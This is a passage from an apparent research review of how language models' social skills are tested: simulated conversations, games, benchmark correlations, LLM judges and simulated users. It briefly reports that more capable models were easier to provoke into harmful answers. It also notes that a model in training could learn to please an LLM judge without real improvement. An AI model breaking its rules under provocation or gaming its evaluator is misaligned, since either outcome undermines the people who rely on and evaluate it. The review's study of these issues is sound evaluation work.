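The characters in SOTOPIA usually say clearly what they mean, which makes their conversations easier than real ones often are. In SocialVeil, Xuan and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to play a character who communicates badly in one of three ways. The character could be vague ("It might work… you know what I mean"), follow different cultural conventions, such as saying "We'll think about it" to mean no, or be too upset to explain themselves. The model being tested played the other character and received no warning.

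Across four small models, mutual understanding fell by more than 45 percent on average. A vague partner lowered GPT-4o-mini's score for mutual understanding from 4.56 to 1.76 out of 5, and its goal score from 7.60 to 5.61 out of 10. An upset partner did the most harm to the relationship. Telling the models to ask clarifying questions and check that they had understood barely helped.

That last result is surprising, because most people would recommend asking what someone means. But the difficult partner also had instructions to obstruct understanding, for example by not confirming whether the other player had understood correctly. A person might not do much better with such a partner. The low scores therefore partly measure how difficult the partner was, and testing people in the same role would help to show how much is due to the models.

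### Seeing the other person

All these tests describe gestures, such as shrugs, in text. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Interaction*, built a simulated 3D world called ALIVE-World, in which a model has to see gestures for itself. In one setting, the model works as a seller in a clothes shop. It sees from the seller's point of view, walks up to customers, gestures and talks. In the other, it joins a leaderless group discussion and tries to win support for its own proposal. Simulated people can act at the same time, so they can interrupt one another or walk off while the model is still talking.

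The software keeps a running record of each customer's mood, attitude to the seller and interest in particular clothes. Xu and colleagues use this record to score four steps separately. Suppose a customer glances at the door. The model has to notice the glance (perception), realise that the customer is losing interest (understanding), say or do something that revives it (influence), and make the sale (outcome). If the customer leaves without buying, researchers can see which step went wrong, which they can't do from SOTOPIA's goal score alone.

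Xu and colleagues tested 12 models that can process images. They found that a model could be good at reading customers' social cues without being good at changing their minds. As with Llama-2 in rock-paper-scissors, knowing something about the other person didn't guarantee a good response. The models also had trouble telling exactly where people were looking and dealing with several people at once. The shop's measure of influence is limited because it rewards any increase in a customer's intention to buy, so a seller who talked someone into a coat they couldn't afford would score well.

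## Does a high static score predict good conduct in conversation?

A static score could help people choose between models if models with higher scores also tend to handle conversations better. It could also guide training if raising a model's score made it better to talk to. The first condition can hold without the second. Pupils who do well in spelling tests usually write better essays, partly because both depend on how much they have read, but a month of spelling drills may do nothing for their essays.

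### Comparing models

He and colleagues compared ten models' ratings in SocialGym's games with their scores on several static benchmarks. ToMBench and the multiple-choice questions from FANToM test theory of mind. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, test general knowledge and reasoning.

They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two tests:

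ρ = 1 − (6 × Σd²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. ρ is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the overall game ratings and ToMBench, the squared differences add up to 18.5 (two models tie and share a place), so ρ is 1 − 111 ÷ 990, or about 0.89.

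| Game rating | ToMBench | FANToM | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Hidden roles | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Matrix games | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Economic games | 0.05 | 0.41 | −0.05 | −0.09 |

The models that did well on the theory-of-mind tests also tended to win games such as Werewolves, which depend heavily on conversation. When He and colleagues removed the discussion from Werewolves, the win rate of GPT-5-mini's Villagers fell from 96 percent to 30 percent. Letting the models reason privately instead didn't help. The high correlation for hidden-role games therefore seems to involve what the models say to one another.

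But a test of general knowledge predicted the overall ratings almost as well. Ten models are also too few to measure a correlation precisely. A standard approximation converts ρ into

z = ½ × ln((1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ))

which has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(n − 3), or 0.38 for ten models. FANToM's 0.83 becomes a z of 1.19. Going about two standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95 percent range of roughly 0.4 to 0.96. The range for MMLU-Pro is about 0.3 to 0.95, so these results can't establish that the social test is the better predictor.

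The wide range of models also makes high correlations likely. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest, scored 41 percent on MMLU-Pro and 50 percent on ToMBench, while GPT-5-mini scored 83 and 78 percent. Larger models are usually better at almost everything, including following long instructions and remembering the rules of a game. Similarly, a five-year-old, a ten-year-old and an adult would probably rank in the same order on a vocabulary test and in a sprint, even though vocabulary doesn't affect running speed.

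People choosing a model usually compare a few of similar strength. Among SocialGym's six highest-rated models, the correlation between overall rating and ToMBench score falls to about 0.70, while the correlation between overall rating and MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, is 0.81. Six models are too few for much confidence in either figure, but ToMBench's apparent advantage over MMLU-Pro is clearly fragile.

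The full group shows some evidence of a specifically social link. With MMLU-Pro rank held constant, the models' overall ratings still correlate at about 0.7 with each theory-of-mind test. With so few models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from close to zero to above 0.9.

The static tests were much worse at predicting results in the matrix and economic games. For the economic games, this may be partly because the ratings are unreliable. They come from only two games, and rankings based on random halves of the data agreed only moderately (0.68). The matrix ratings are more consistent (0.89), but they may not measure much social skill. The median model was only 10 Elo points better than random play, compared with 205 points in the hidden-role games. In some matrix games, random play is hard to beat however well a player understands people.

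### Keeping a secret

He and colleagues also measured how often models kept their side's secret. In the Chameleon, they counted the games in which a model's Citizens kept the secret word out of their clues. In Spyfall, where everyone but the Spy knows a shared location, they counted the games in which those players never named it in public.

These measures correlated with FANToM at 0.85 and 0.91, but with MMLU-Pro and GPQA at only 0.34 to 0.51. These correlations are better evidence for static tests than the overall ratings are, because they connect similar skills. FANToM tests whether a model can track who knows what, and a player has to do the same to avoid giving a secret away. However, the Chameleon measure covers only the clues. GPT-4o had the highest FANToM score of the ten models, but it nearly always gave the word away in the later discussion.

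Another comparison shows how much a static test's scoring can matter. ConfAIde, a static benchmark, tests whether a model recognises when it shouldn't share private information. Its scores seemed unrelated to keeping secrets, with correlations of −0.32 and 0.09 with the secret-keeping measures. But the scoring counted any mention of the person with the secret as a leak, even if the model named them only to explain how its suggested reply would protect them. When He and colleagues scored only the suggested reply, the correlations rose to 0.37 and 0.73.

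### Llama-2 and GPT-3.5

Even a high correlation across a group of models doesn't guarantee that a static test will rank every pair of them correctly. For example, Gemma3-4B scored lower than Qwen2.5-3B on ToMBench (56 percent versus 65 percent) but has a higher overall rating in SocialGym.

In SOTOPIA, Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-2 70B did worse than GPT-3.5 in conversation, even though it had matched or beaten GPT-3.5 on several static tests of language understanding. The exception was when each talked to MPT-30B, the weakest model, which tended to make its partners perform worse.

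Zhou and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 had less training on human feedback and conversations with users. This is plausible because such training gives a model practice at responding to people, which Llama-2 often failed to do. But they didn't test this explanation, for example by giving the same model different amounts of this training. Llama-2's chat version had also received training on human feedback, so the difference would have to be in the amount or quality of that training.

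The comparison also involves only two models, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of the static results may come from different versions of GPT-3.5. The static tests mostly measured general language understanding. The result is therefore a good reason not to choose a conversational model by its general benchmark scores, but it doesn't show that scores on a social test such as SocialIQA would have been misleading too.

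### SocialIQA as a predictor

Few studies have used SocialIQA itself to predict how models do in conversation. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) included it among 160 benchmark scores for four Llama 2 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. At least three people then compared each model answer with GPT-3.5's on a scale from 1 to 7, across 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations.

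Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with people's preferences, but some, including SocialIQA and COPA, a small test of causes and effects, correlated weakly or not at all. HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA were among the better predictors.

SocialIQA's poor result is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. With that few, the standard error of z is 1, so a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.96 to 0.96. The models also differed mainly in size. If people preferred the larger models, any benchmark whose scores rose steadily with size would look like a good predictor. HellaSwag did well here even though models often choose the same ending without reading the description. SocialIQA may have done badly because its scores changed little or unevenly from one size to the next, regardless of what it measures about social knowledge.

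The preferences also covered much more than social skill. People asked the models for facts, recipes, code and help with writing, and Schaeffer and colleagues averaged each benchmark's correlations over all the categories. A model might handle an upset user badly and still do well overall because it gave good recipes.

In the categories for safety and for attempts to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, models that scored higher on most benchmarks tended to do worse with the human judges. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into breaking the rules. This evidence is also weak because it comes from only four models, but it suggests that people may judge a model to be both more helpful and less well behaved.

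The second study, *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025), used SocialIQA to test social commonsense. It compared eight openly available models on tests of separate abilities, large question-and-answer benchmarks and dialogue games such as Taboo. Emotional intelligence and theory of mind were more closely linked to the games than to the large benchmarks. Momentè and colleagues don't draw this conclusion about SocialIQA, and they call the whole analysis speculative because researchers haven't yet designed good tests of these abilities for language models.

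Their other main finding is that Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B had similar scores on the large benchmarks but performed very differently in several of the games, including one that tests whether a model can keep track of what it has told one partner but not another. Static scores may separate a weak model from a strong one but be little help in choosing between two strong ones.

No comparable study seems to exist for Social Chemistry. Researchers would need to choose one of the many possible tests based on the dataset, score a range of models on it, and then observe how those models treat people in conversation. For now, it is an assumption that a model with good judgment on Social Chemistry will also behave considerately.

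### Raising the score

Gong and colleagues tested the second possible use directly. They took methods that other researchers had developed to improve theory-of-mind scores, applied them to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and measured whether the models became better at working with people. There were four methods:

- **Foresee and reflect:** instructions to work out what the user is trying to do and what they might need next before answering.
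- **Perspective-taking:** instructions to consider what the user knows and wants, and then answer with that in mind.
- **Supervised fine-tuning:** further training on theory-of-mind stories with the answers provided.
- **Reinforcement learning:** training that rewards the model for reaching the right answers to such stories. They could use this only on Llama.

The original methods were for stories about other people, so Gong and colleagues adapted them to conversation. They rewrote the instructions to suit talking to a user and replaced the main character's name in the training stories with "I".

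They then tested the models on nine tasks. Seven had a definite goal: answering questions in five subjects with a simulated user, writing code and editing documents. The other two were mental health counselling and emotional support, scored on seven qualities of the replies, including listening, empathy and safety.

The table shows how much each method changed the models' scores. HiToM is a static test about what characters believe about one another's beliefs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change in overall score, and a lower average rank means people liked the model's replies more.

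| Model and method | HiToM, points | Questions in five subjects, points | Counselling | Emotional support | Average rank from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unchanged | – | – | – | – | 2.53 of 4 |
| GPT-4o, foresee and reflect | +1.7 | +0.25 | +0.21* | +0.18* | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o, perspective-taking | +2.3 | −0.55 | +0.21* | +0.06* | 2.43 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | +3.0 | +0.13 | +0.03 | +0.11* | 2.56 |
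| Llama, unchanged | – | – | – | – | 3.09 of 5 |
| Llama, foresee and reflect | +5.3 | −0.40 | +0.02 | +0.05 | 2.97 |
| Llama, perspective-taking | +4.0 | −1.53 | +0.12* | +0.08* | 2.88 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | +4.6 | −1.76 | −0.01 | −0.06* | 2.98 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | not reported | −0.57 | +0.01 | −0.06* | 3.08 |

None of the methods significantly improved any of the goal-oriented tasks. One made a task significantly worse, lowering fine-tuned Llama's physics score by 6.55 points. That drop may be due to chance, since about two of the 42 comparisons in the question-answering part alone would look significantly worse even if the methods had no effect. GPT-4o's largest gain was 4.3 points on moral questions, which was not quite significant.

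The methods improved counselling and emotional support more, at least with GPT-4o. Its best overall counselling score rose from 7.37 to 7.58, with a gain of 0.49 in listening. Llama gained less, and training it with reinforcement learning lowered its scores for ethical conduct by 0.35 in counselling and 0.40 in emotional support.

The gains in counselling may not come from better theory of mind. Under the foresee-and-reflect instructions, the model also had to keep a helpful, engaging and supportive tone, which alone could raise its empathy score. Comparing this model with one told only to be supportive would help separate the effect of tone from that of theory of mind.

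### How strong a test was it?

One objection is that most of the static gains were small. GPT-4o's HiToM accuracy rose by no more than 3 points, which may be too little to visibly change its conversations. But a method can also lower a static score and still help in conversation. Perspective-taking lowered both models' scores on ToMi, the test about moved objects, by about 1 point for GPT-4o and 2.6 for Llama, yet it improved counselling for both.

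Reinforcement learning is a better test, because it raised Llama's ToMi score from 60.5 to 80.6 percent. The resulting model did no better than the original in counselling and slightly worse in emotional support, although it should have benefited the most if skill at these stories carried over to conversation. When people compared replies from the five Llama versions, they ranked its reply first 11 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the original.

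Those rankings come from a study in which 100 people each chose a topic, such as a breakup or trouble sleeping, and talked about it for three rounds. Half compared the GPT-4o versions and half the Llama versions, without knowing which version wrote each reply. Gong and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and close to 0 if there is no agreement. W was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama. It would average 0.02 if 50 people ranked replies at random, so neither group showed any sign of a shared preference.

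The groups were large enough to give the study a good chance of detecting a W of 0.10, which would still be weak agreement. It could have missed a very slight shared preference, but probably not a clear one. Some people may also have had strong but opposing preferences that cancelled out. In their comments, some wanted sympathy before advice, while others found that tiresome and asked for a short list of things to do. One complained that the models "just jump into solutions" instead of asking questions first.

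The rankings may also understate differences that build up over a conversation. After each round, the conversation continued from the reply the person had ranked first, whichever model had written it. A model that misunderstood someone in the first round therefore didn't have to continue from its own mistaken reply in the second, as it would in ordinary use.

The study gives convincing reasons not to assume that a higher theory-of-mind score will make a model better to talk to. It doesn't rule out that improving theory of mind could help. The study used narrow methods and two base models from 2024, and training on conversations might produce a more useful skill than training on stories about moved objects.

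### Understanding someone and answering them

A model may also understand a person well and still reply poorly. *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) scores understanding and replies separately, using real conversations from a Chinese social networking app. Each conversation ends with a message that is hard to answer, such as a sarcastic remark, a refusal or a question that tests whether someone is serious about a relationship. The model has to analyse the message and write a reply.

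Three annotators with backgrounds in psychology and linguistics scored eight models on 312 of the conversations. They gave each part of the analysis 0 if it was wrong, 5 if it was correct but shallow, and 10 if it was insightful. They scored the replies on the same scale. For comparison, a graduate student with a background in psychology did the same tasks.

| Who answered | Other person's motivation | Cause of that motivation | Other person's emotion | Reply written directly |
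|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.04 | 8.01 | 9.06 | 5.94 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.62 | 7.57 | 8.95 | 5.28 |
| GPT-4o | 5.63 | 5.72 | 7.65 | 4.54 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro Character | 2.63 | 2.63 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Human expert | 5.68 | 5.41 | 6.99 | 6.40 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far above the human expert at explaining the other person's message but below the expert at answering it. Doubao 1.5 Pro Character gave by far the worst explanations of the eight models, yet its replies scored higher than GPT-4o's. Across the eight models, the average score for the three kinds of understanding correlates with reply quality at about 0.67, but with so few models the true correlation could be close to zero.

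The scoring may partly explain the gap between the models and the expert. The models wrote longer and more detailed analyses, which would help them earn a 10 for insight, but a person may understand a message without spelling out every possible motive. To score 10, a reply had to steer the conversation and show "social value and personal charisma", so a kind, modest answer might have received only a 5. The models were also compared with only one expert.

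Huang and colleagues also tested whether models replied better when they wrote out their analysis first. Annotators preferred the direct replies, written without the analysis, for all eight models, though only narrowly for GPT-4o. In one conversation, a model wrote in its analysis that it should change the subject after a difficult exchange about having a call. Its reply followed this plan literally and came across as awkward, while the direct reply moved naturally from negotiating about the call to keeping the other person company.

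The average scores are less clear. GPT-4o's replies averaged 5.07 when written after an analysis and 4.54 when written directly, and two other models also scored higher with the analysis. So it isn't certain that analysing the situation makes replies worse, but the results give little reason to expect reliable improvement.

SI-Bench uses fixed transcripts, so the annotators had to judge for themselves whether a joke would have eased the tension or ended the conversation. Even so, the benchmark can show the difference between recognizing a feeling and responding well to it, which a SocialIQA item cannot. A model could correctly choose "she feels rejected" from three options and then write a message that makes her feel worse.

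## How far can interactive scores be trusted?

Besides the model under test, an interactive score depends on who judges the conversation, who the partner is, which situations the researchers chose, and luck. If interactive ratings change from one run to the next, no static test can fully predict them. As a rule of thumb, even a perfect predictor can't correlate with a set of ratings more strongly than the square root of their reliability. The reliability of SocialGym's economic games was 0.68, so the ceiling there is about 0.82. ToMBench's correlation with those ratings was only 0.05, which unreliable ratings alone probably don't explain.

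### The judge

Most SOTOPIA scores come from a language model acting as the judge. To test whether GPT-4 could do this, Zhou and colleagues had crowdworkers score 200 episodes on the same seven dimensions and with the same instructions as GPT-4. They averaged the workers' ratings and correlated the averages with GPT-4's ratings.

| Dimension | Correlation when models played | Correlation when people played |
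|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secret | 0.22 | – |

The squared correlation between GPT-4's scores and the workers' scores shows that they share about half their variation for goals but only 5 percent for secrets. The figure for secrets may be low partly because those scores varied little. Models lost an average of 0.14 points or less on a scale that goes down to −10, so nearly all the scores were close to zero, and a few disagreements were enough to lower the correlation. But GPT-4 also often scored secrets and social rules higher than any of the workers did, which suggests that it missed breaches people noticed.

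GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when the two disagreed. If it did this equally for every model, the ranking wouldn't change, but it could distort the ranking by favouring its own conversations, a known bias of LLM judges. The 20 hard tasks show little sign of this bias, since human raters gave GPT-4's performance higher goal scores than GPT-4 did. Human scores are also an imperfect standard, as the workers agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50.

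### Why LLM judges do well in one study and badly in another

*Social Arena* gives a much less favourable picture of LLM judges. In one of its situations, two former colleagues meet for coffee. One has just raised money for his company, and the other is worried about a reorganisation at work. Two models each write the next reply, and an annotator decides which is better, or whether both are good or both poor. On 152 samples, human annotators matched the experts' label 84 percent of the time, while four LLM judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched it 43 to 45 percent of the time. The LLM judges' reasons matched the experts' in 16 to 25 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for the human annotators.

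He and colleagues got a very different result when they had Qwen3.8-27B score every SocialGym player on SOTOPIA's dimensions. They compared 15,501 pairs of players who had finished the same game with different results. In 92.5 percent of pairs, the model gave the higher overall score to the player who had done better, or in 81.0 percent when they left out the goal dimension.

The number of possible answers explains part of the difference. SocialGym's comparison has two, so guessing would be right half the time. *Social Arena* has four, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time if all four were equally common. The last column below corrects for guessing as kappa does, so 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement.

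| Comparison | Agreement | Beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| SocialGym, all seven dimensions | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| SocialGym, without goals | 81.0% | 0.62 |
| *Social Arena*, human annotators | 83.6% | 0.78 |
| *Social Arena*, LLM judges | 43–45% | 0.24–0.26 |

A large gap remains, probably because the judges had different tasks. The SocialGym judge could see the outcome in the transcript. If the Werewolves won, for example, scoring their goal takes little more than careful reading. Leaving out the goal score doesn't fully remove this advantage, because a judge that knows who won may also find the winner more believable. In *Social Arena* nobody wins, and the judge has to decide which of two single replies is better before anyone has reacted to them. SocialGym's players also included very weak models, whose mistakes are easier to spot.

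LLM judges seem fairly good at recognising a result stated explicitly in the conversation, and much worse at deciding which of two replies a person would prefer. SOTOPIA requires both kinds of judgment. For example, a judge can find the price of the antique chair in the text, but the text may not show whether the haggling annoyed the seller.

Averaging over many conversations helps when a judge's mistakes are random. Across SocialGym's ten models, the judge's average scores put the models in almost the same order as the game ratings, with a correlation of 0.98, or 0.95 without goals. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias. To detect one, researchers should have people score a sample of the same conversations and report how well the judge agrees with them on each dimension. Having people score everything is expensive. Recruiting and training annotators for *Social Arena* cost $132,400,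 or about $7.50 for each of its 17,676 votes.

### The partner

A weak partner can lower or raise a score. Two SOTOPIA players who have to find a mutual friend both fail if one won't answer questions. In a competitive game, a weak opponent makes winning easier.

Elo ratings correct for the strength of the opponent, and in SocialGym every model also faced a balanced set of the others. To check the correction, He and colleagues recalculated each model's rating separately against strong, middling and weak opponents. The ratings changed by only 8 points on average, compared with a gap of 200 points between the best and worst models. SOTOPIA's averages don't correct for the strength of a model's partners. If researchers replaced MPT-30B with a stronger model, the other models' averages would probably rise even though they hadn't improved. Scores from two SOTOPIA studies are therefore comparable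 only if the models had the same partners.

In some simulations, a single model writes both sides of the conversation. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared this setup with more realistic ones in which each side has private information. Models did better when one model wrote everything and struggled when information was private. A model writing the whole chair sale would know both target prices, so it could steer the characters to a deal without either having to find out what the other wants. SOTOPIA avoids this even when the same model plays both characters, because each copy is given only its own character's goal.

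### Simulated people

Simulated partners can also be easier to deal with than real ones. The best evidence comes from τ-bench, which tests how AI agents handle customer-service requests such as changing a flight, normally with a language model playing the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks with 31 simulated customers.

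The simulated customers were too cooperative, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. They tended to give all their details at once and seldom seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, while people were more likely to object. The simulated customers also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55 percent of the scale's length.

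The researchers combined behaviour, task results and ratings into an index of how closely a simulated customer resembles people, from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. All four models trained to imitate people scored below Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary small model. The human figures come from people playing a customer, and someone whose own flight had been cancelled might be even harder to deal with.

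*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the same agent, GPT-4o, and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on τ-bench's shopping tasks ranged from 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the agent.

Seshadri and colleagues then had people in four countries do 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The agent had succeeded on 50 percent of these tasks with simulated customers, and it succeeded on 45.2 percent with Americans. These totals are close because larger differences at individual levels partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded 31 percent of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, but only 39 percent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60 percent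 of runs. Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be luck, because they were chosen on the basis of just five runs. If the agent failed a task five times by bad luck, it would probably do better on another try, even with the same simulated customer. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the drop from 60 to 39 percent.

The simulation also hid differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded on 50.6 percent of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English, but 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The simulated customers' results were also less accurate for the Black speakers, with an average error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for the white speakers.

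The choice of simulator also matters in conversations that are freer than customer service. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, adapted SOTOPIA's software to create 23,400 conversations between simulated users and AI assistants. They measured how often users treated the assistant as having a mind, for example when a user asked what it thought. The model playing the user affected how often this happened and which personality traits made it more common. Giving the assistant a memory of the user made the behavior more common with only some of the user models. Researchers who use only one simulator might therefore report an effect that wouldn't appear with another.

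Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results for several user models. This would show how much the results depend on the choice of user model, but all the models could still be too polite in the same way. Detecting a shared error requires a comparison with real people, at least on a sample of the tasks.

### Few situations and few conversations

SOTOPIA has 90 scenarios and a hard set of 20 tasks, compared with Social Chemistry's 104,000 situations. A small set may miss some of the situations in which models differ. In *Social Arena*, model rankings were fairly stable within categories such as friendship, romance, family and conversations with strangers, but often changed between categories. Someone relying on a test made up mostly of bargaining could therefore choose the wrong model for conversations about a breakup.

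A small number of conversations also makes a score less precise. In its general form, the standard error is

standard error = s ÷ √n

where s is the standard deviation of individual scores and n is the number of them. For SocialIQA's right-or-wrong items, s is 40 points out of 100 at 80 percent accuracy. Suppose SOTOPIA's goal scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 on their 10-point scale, which is 25 points out of 100. The last column of the table gives the gap between two models that would be clearly more than chance, taken as two standard errors of the difference.

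| Test | Number of scores | Standard error, out of 100 | Gap needed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA dev set | 1,954 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| All SOTOPIA tasks, once each | 450 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 40 episodes | 40 | 4.0 | 11 |
| 20 episodes | 20 | 5.6 | 16 |

One conversation provides more information than one right-or-wrong item, because its score can take many values. But 20 or 40 conversations are far too few to separate models of similar strength. In SOTOPIA's comparison with people, GPT-4 scored 1.1 points out of 10 below the people it played with, which is about the smallest difference that 40 episodes can detect. It isn't surprising that only some of the differences in that comparison were statistically significant.

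Running the same scenarios again helps only up to a point. Let a be how much average scores vary between scenarios, and b how much they vary between runs of the same scenario. With k scenarios and m runs of each,

standard error = √(a² ÷ k + b² ÷ (k × m))

Suppose scores on a 10-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 between scenarios and 2 between runs of the same scenario. Running 20 scenarios 100 times each then gives a standard error of 0.34, while running 90 scenarios once each gives 0.26. The 90 conversations give a more precise estimate than the 2,000 because repeated runs don't reduce the error from using few scenarios. Testing two models on the same scenarios makes the comparison between them more precise, because some of the variation in scenario difficulty cancels out. This is also true of static items.

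Interactive tests can be precise if researchers run enough conversations. SocialGym's tournament clearly separated 38 of the 45 possible pairs of models, and a random fifth of its episodes produced nearly the same ranking. The tournament's wide range of models made this easier.

Adding new scenarios is harder than repeating runs on existing ones. Each of the 153 branching stories that Chen and colleagues commissioned for SocialEval averages about 100 exchanges of dialogue, and different inspectors repeatedly checked every story. Stories about conflict and about manipulating someone took more work because there were few published examples, so the benchmark has only ten of each. Language models can write scenarios much faster, as GPT-4 did for SOTOPIA, but people still had to check and correct those scenarios, and they threw out a tenth.

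### Outcomes decided by rules

Anyone who applies the rules of a SocialGym game to the same moves gets the same result, however charming or long-winded the players were. This is especially useful in training, where a model might learn to please an LLM judge without getting better at dealing with people.

Even so, a rule-based score can reflect something other than social skill. SocialGym's players must write each move in a fixed format, and a reply that the software can't use still counts as a move. The software couldn't use 0.6 percent of GPT-5-mini's replies and 11.1 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's, mostly in one card-trading game. Part of the smaller model's low rating may therefore come from trouble with the format.

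Games also leave out much of what makes ordinary conversation difficult. Players can lie without doing anything wrong, and when Qwen3.8-27B scored the games, it gave almost every player full marks for social rules because deception was part of the game. A Survivor player who betrays an ally may win, and the game is then over, but someone who betrays a colleague has to work with that person the next day. In ordinary conversation, people can also change their minds about what they want, so a conversation in which someone decides not to buy the chair after all may have gone well.

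### Two versions of the same situation

In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply rules to more ordinary conversations. In one of their examples, Maya asks her colleague Leo to help with a client pitch. In one version, she can attend and only wants him to review her slides. In the other, she can't attend, so he has to present. Leo can only find out from Maya which version he is in. "Don't worry, I'll take over" sounds kind in both, but it is the wrong plan if she only wants a review.

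The benchmark, HICO-Bench, has 180 such situations, including splitting a repair bill and finding a time to meet. Each situation has two versions that differ in one private fact, and no plan is right in both. A model therefore can't pass both versions with a reply that suits most situations, a kind of shortcut that is also a problem in static tests.

After the conversation, both players separately write down what they agreed. A program checks that the two records match and meet both players' private conditions. An LLM judge then checks that the conversation supports the recorded plan, so that Leo can't promise to present and then record that Maya will. A conversation succeeds only if it passes both checks.

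Kang and colleagues tested 13 models on 240 tasks each, and also had an LLM judge give SOTOPIA's goal scores.

| Model | Goal score, out of 10 | Workable plan | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 49.6% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 73.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 87.5% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 87.1% | 82.5% |

GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher goal score than Gemini 3.7 Flash but passed both checks 30 percentage points less often. With 240 tasks, the standard error of each pass rate is about 3 points, so the difference is far too large to be chance. Among all conversations with a goal score of 8 or more, 36 percent failed at least one check. Models with similarly high goal scores can therefore differ greatly in how often people end up with a plan that works.

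The tested model may not have caused some of those failures. Its partner was always Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the 13 models, which could misunderstand the agreement or record it wrongly. The second check depends on an LLM judge, which is another source of error. Two human experts reviewed 48 conversations and agreed with the program every time, but with the judge only 82 percent of the time. On a separate set of 240 conversations, a second LLM judge agreed with the first in 90 percent of cases. The second judge was more lenient in every case where they differed, and passed 40 percent of the conversations, compared with 30 percent for the first.

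The test seems to depend on what the players learn from each other. Qwen3-8B wrote a workable plan 10 percent of the time when it couldn't talk to its partner, and 60 percent of the time when they could talk.

It is less clear that passing more often makes a model more helpful. Kang and colleagues used the checks to train Qwen3-8B, which raised its pass rate from 20.4 to 28.3 percent. The experts compared 24 pairs of conversations and found the trained model more helpful in 8 and the original more helpful in 5. They rated the two similar in 3 and thought neither had helped enough in the other 8.

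An unpleasant conversation can also produce a workable plan. Leo could review exactly the slides Maya wanted and still leave her feeling incompetent. Kang and colleagues don't cover emotional support or relationships without a clear final outcome, and both would be hard to add in this form. Someone who sits up with a friend after a breakup may help a great deal without the two agreeing on anything a program could check.
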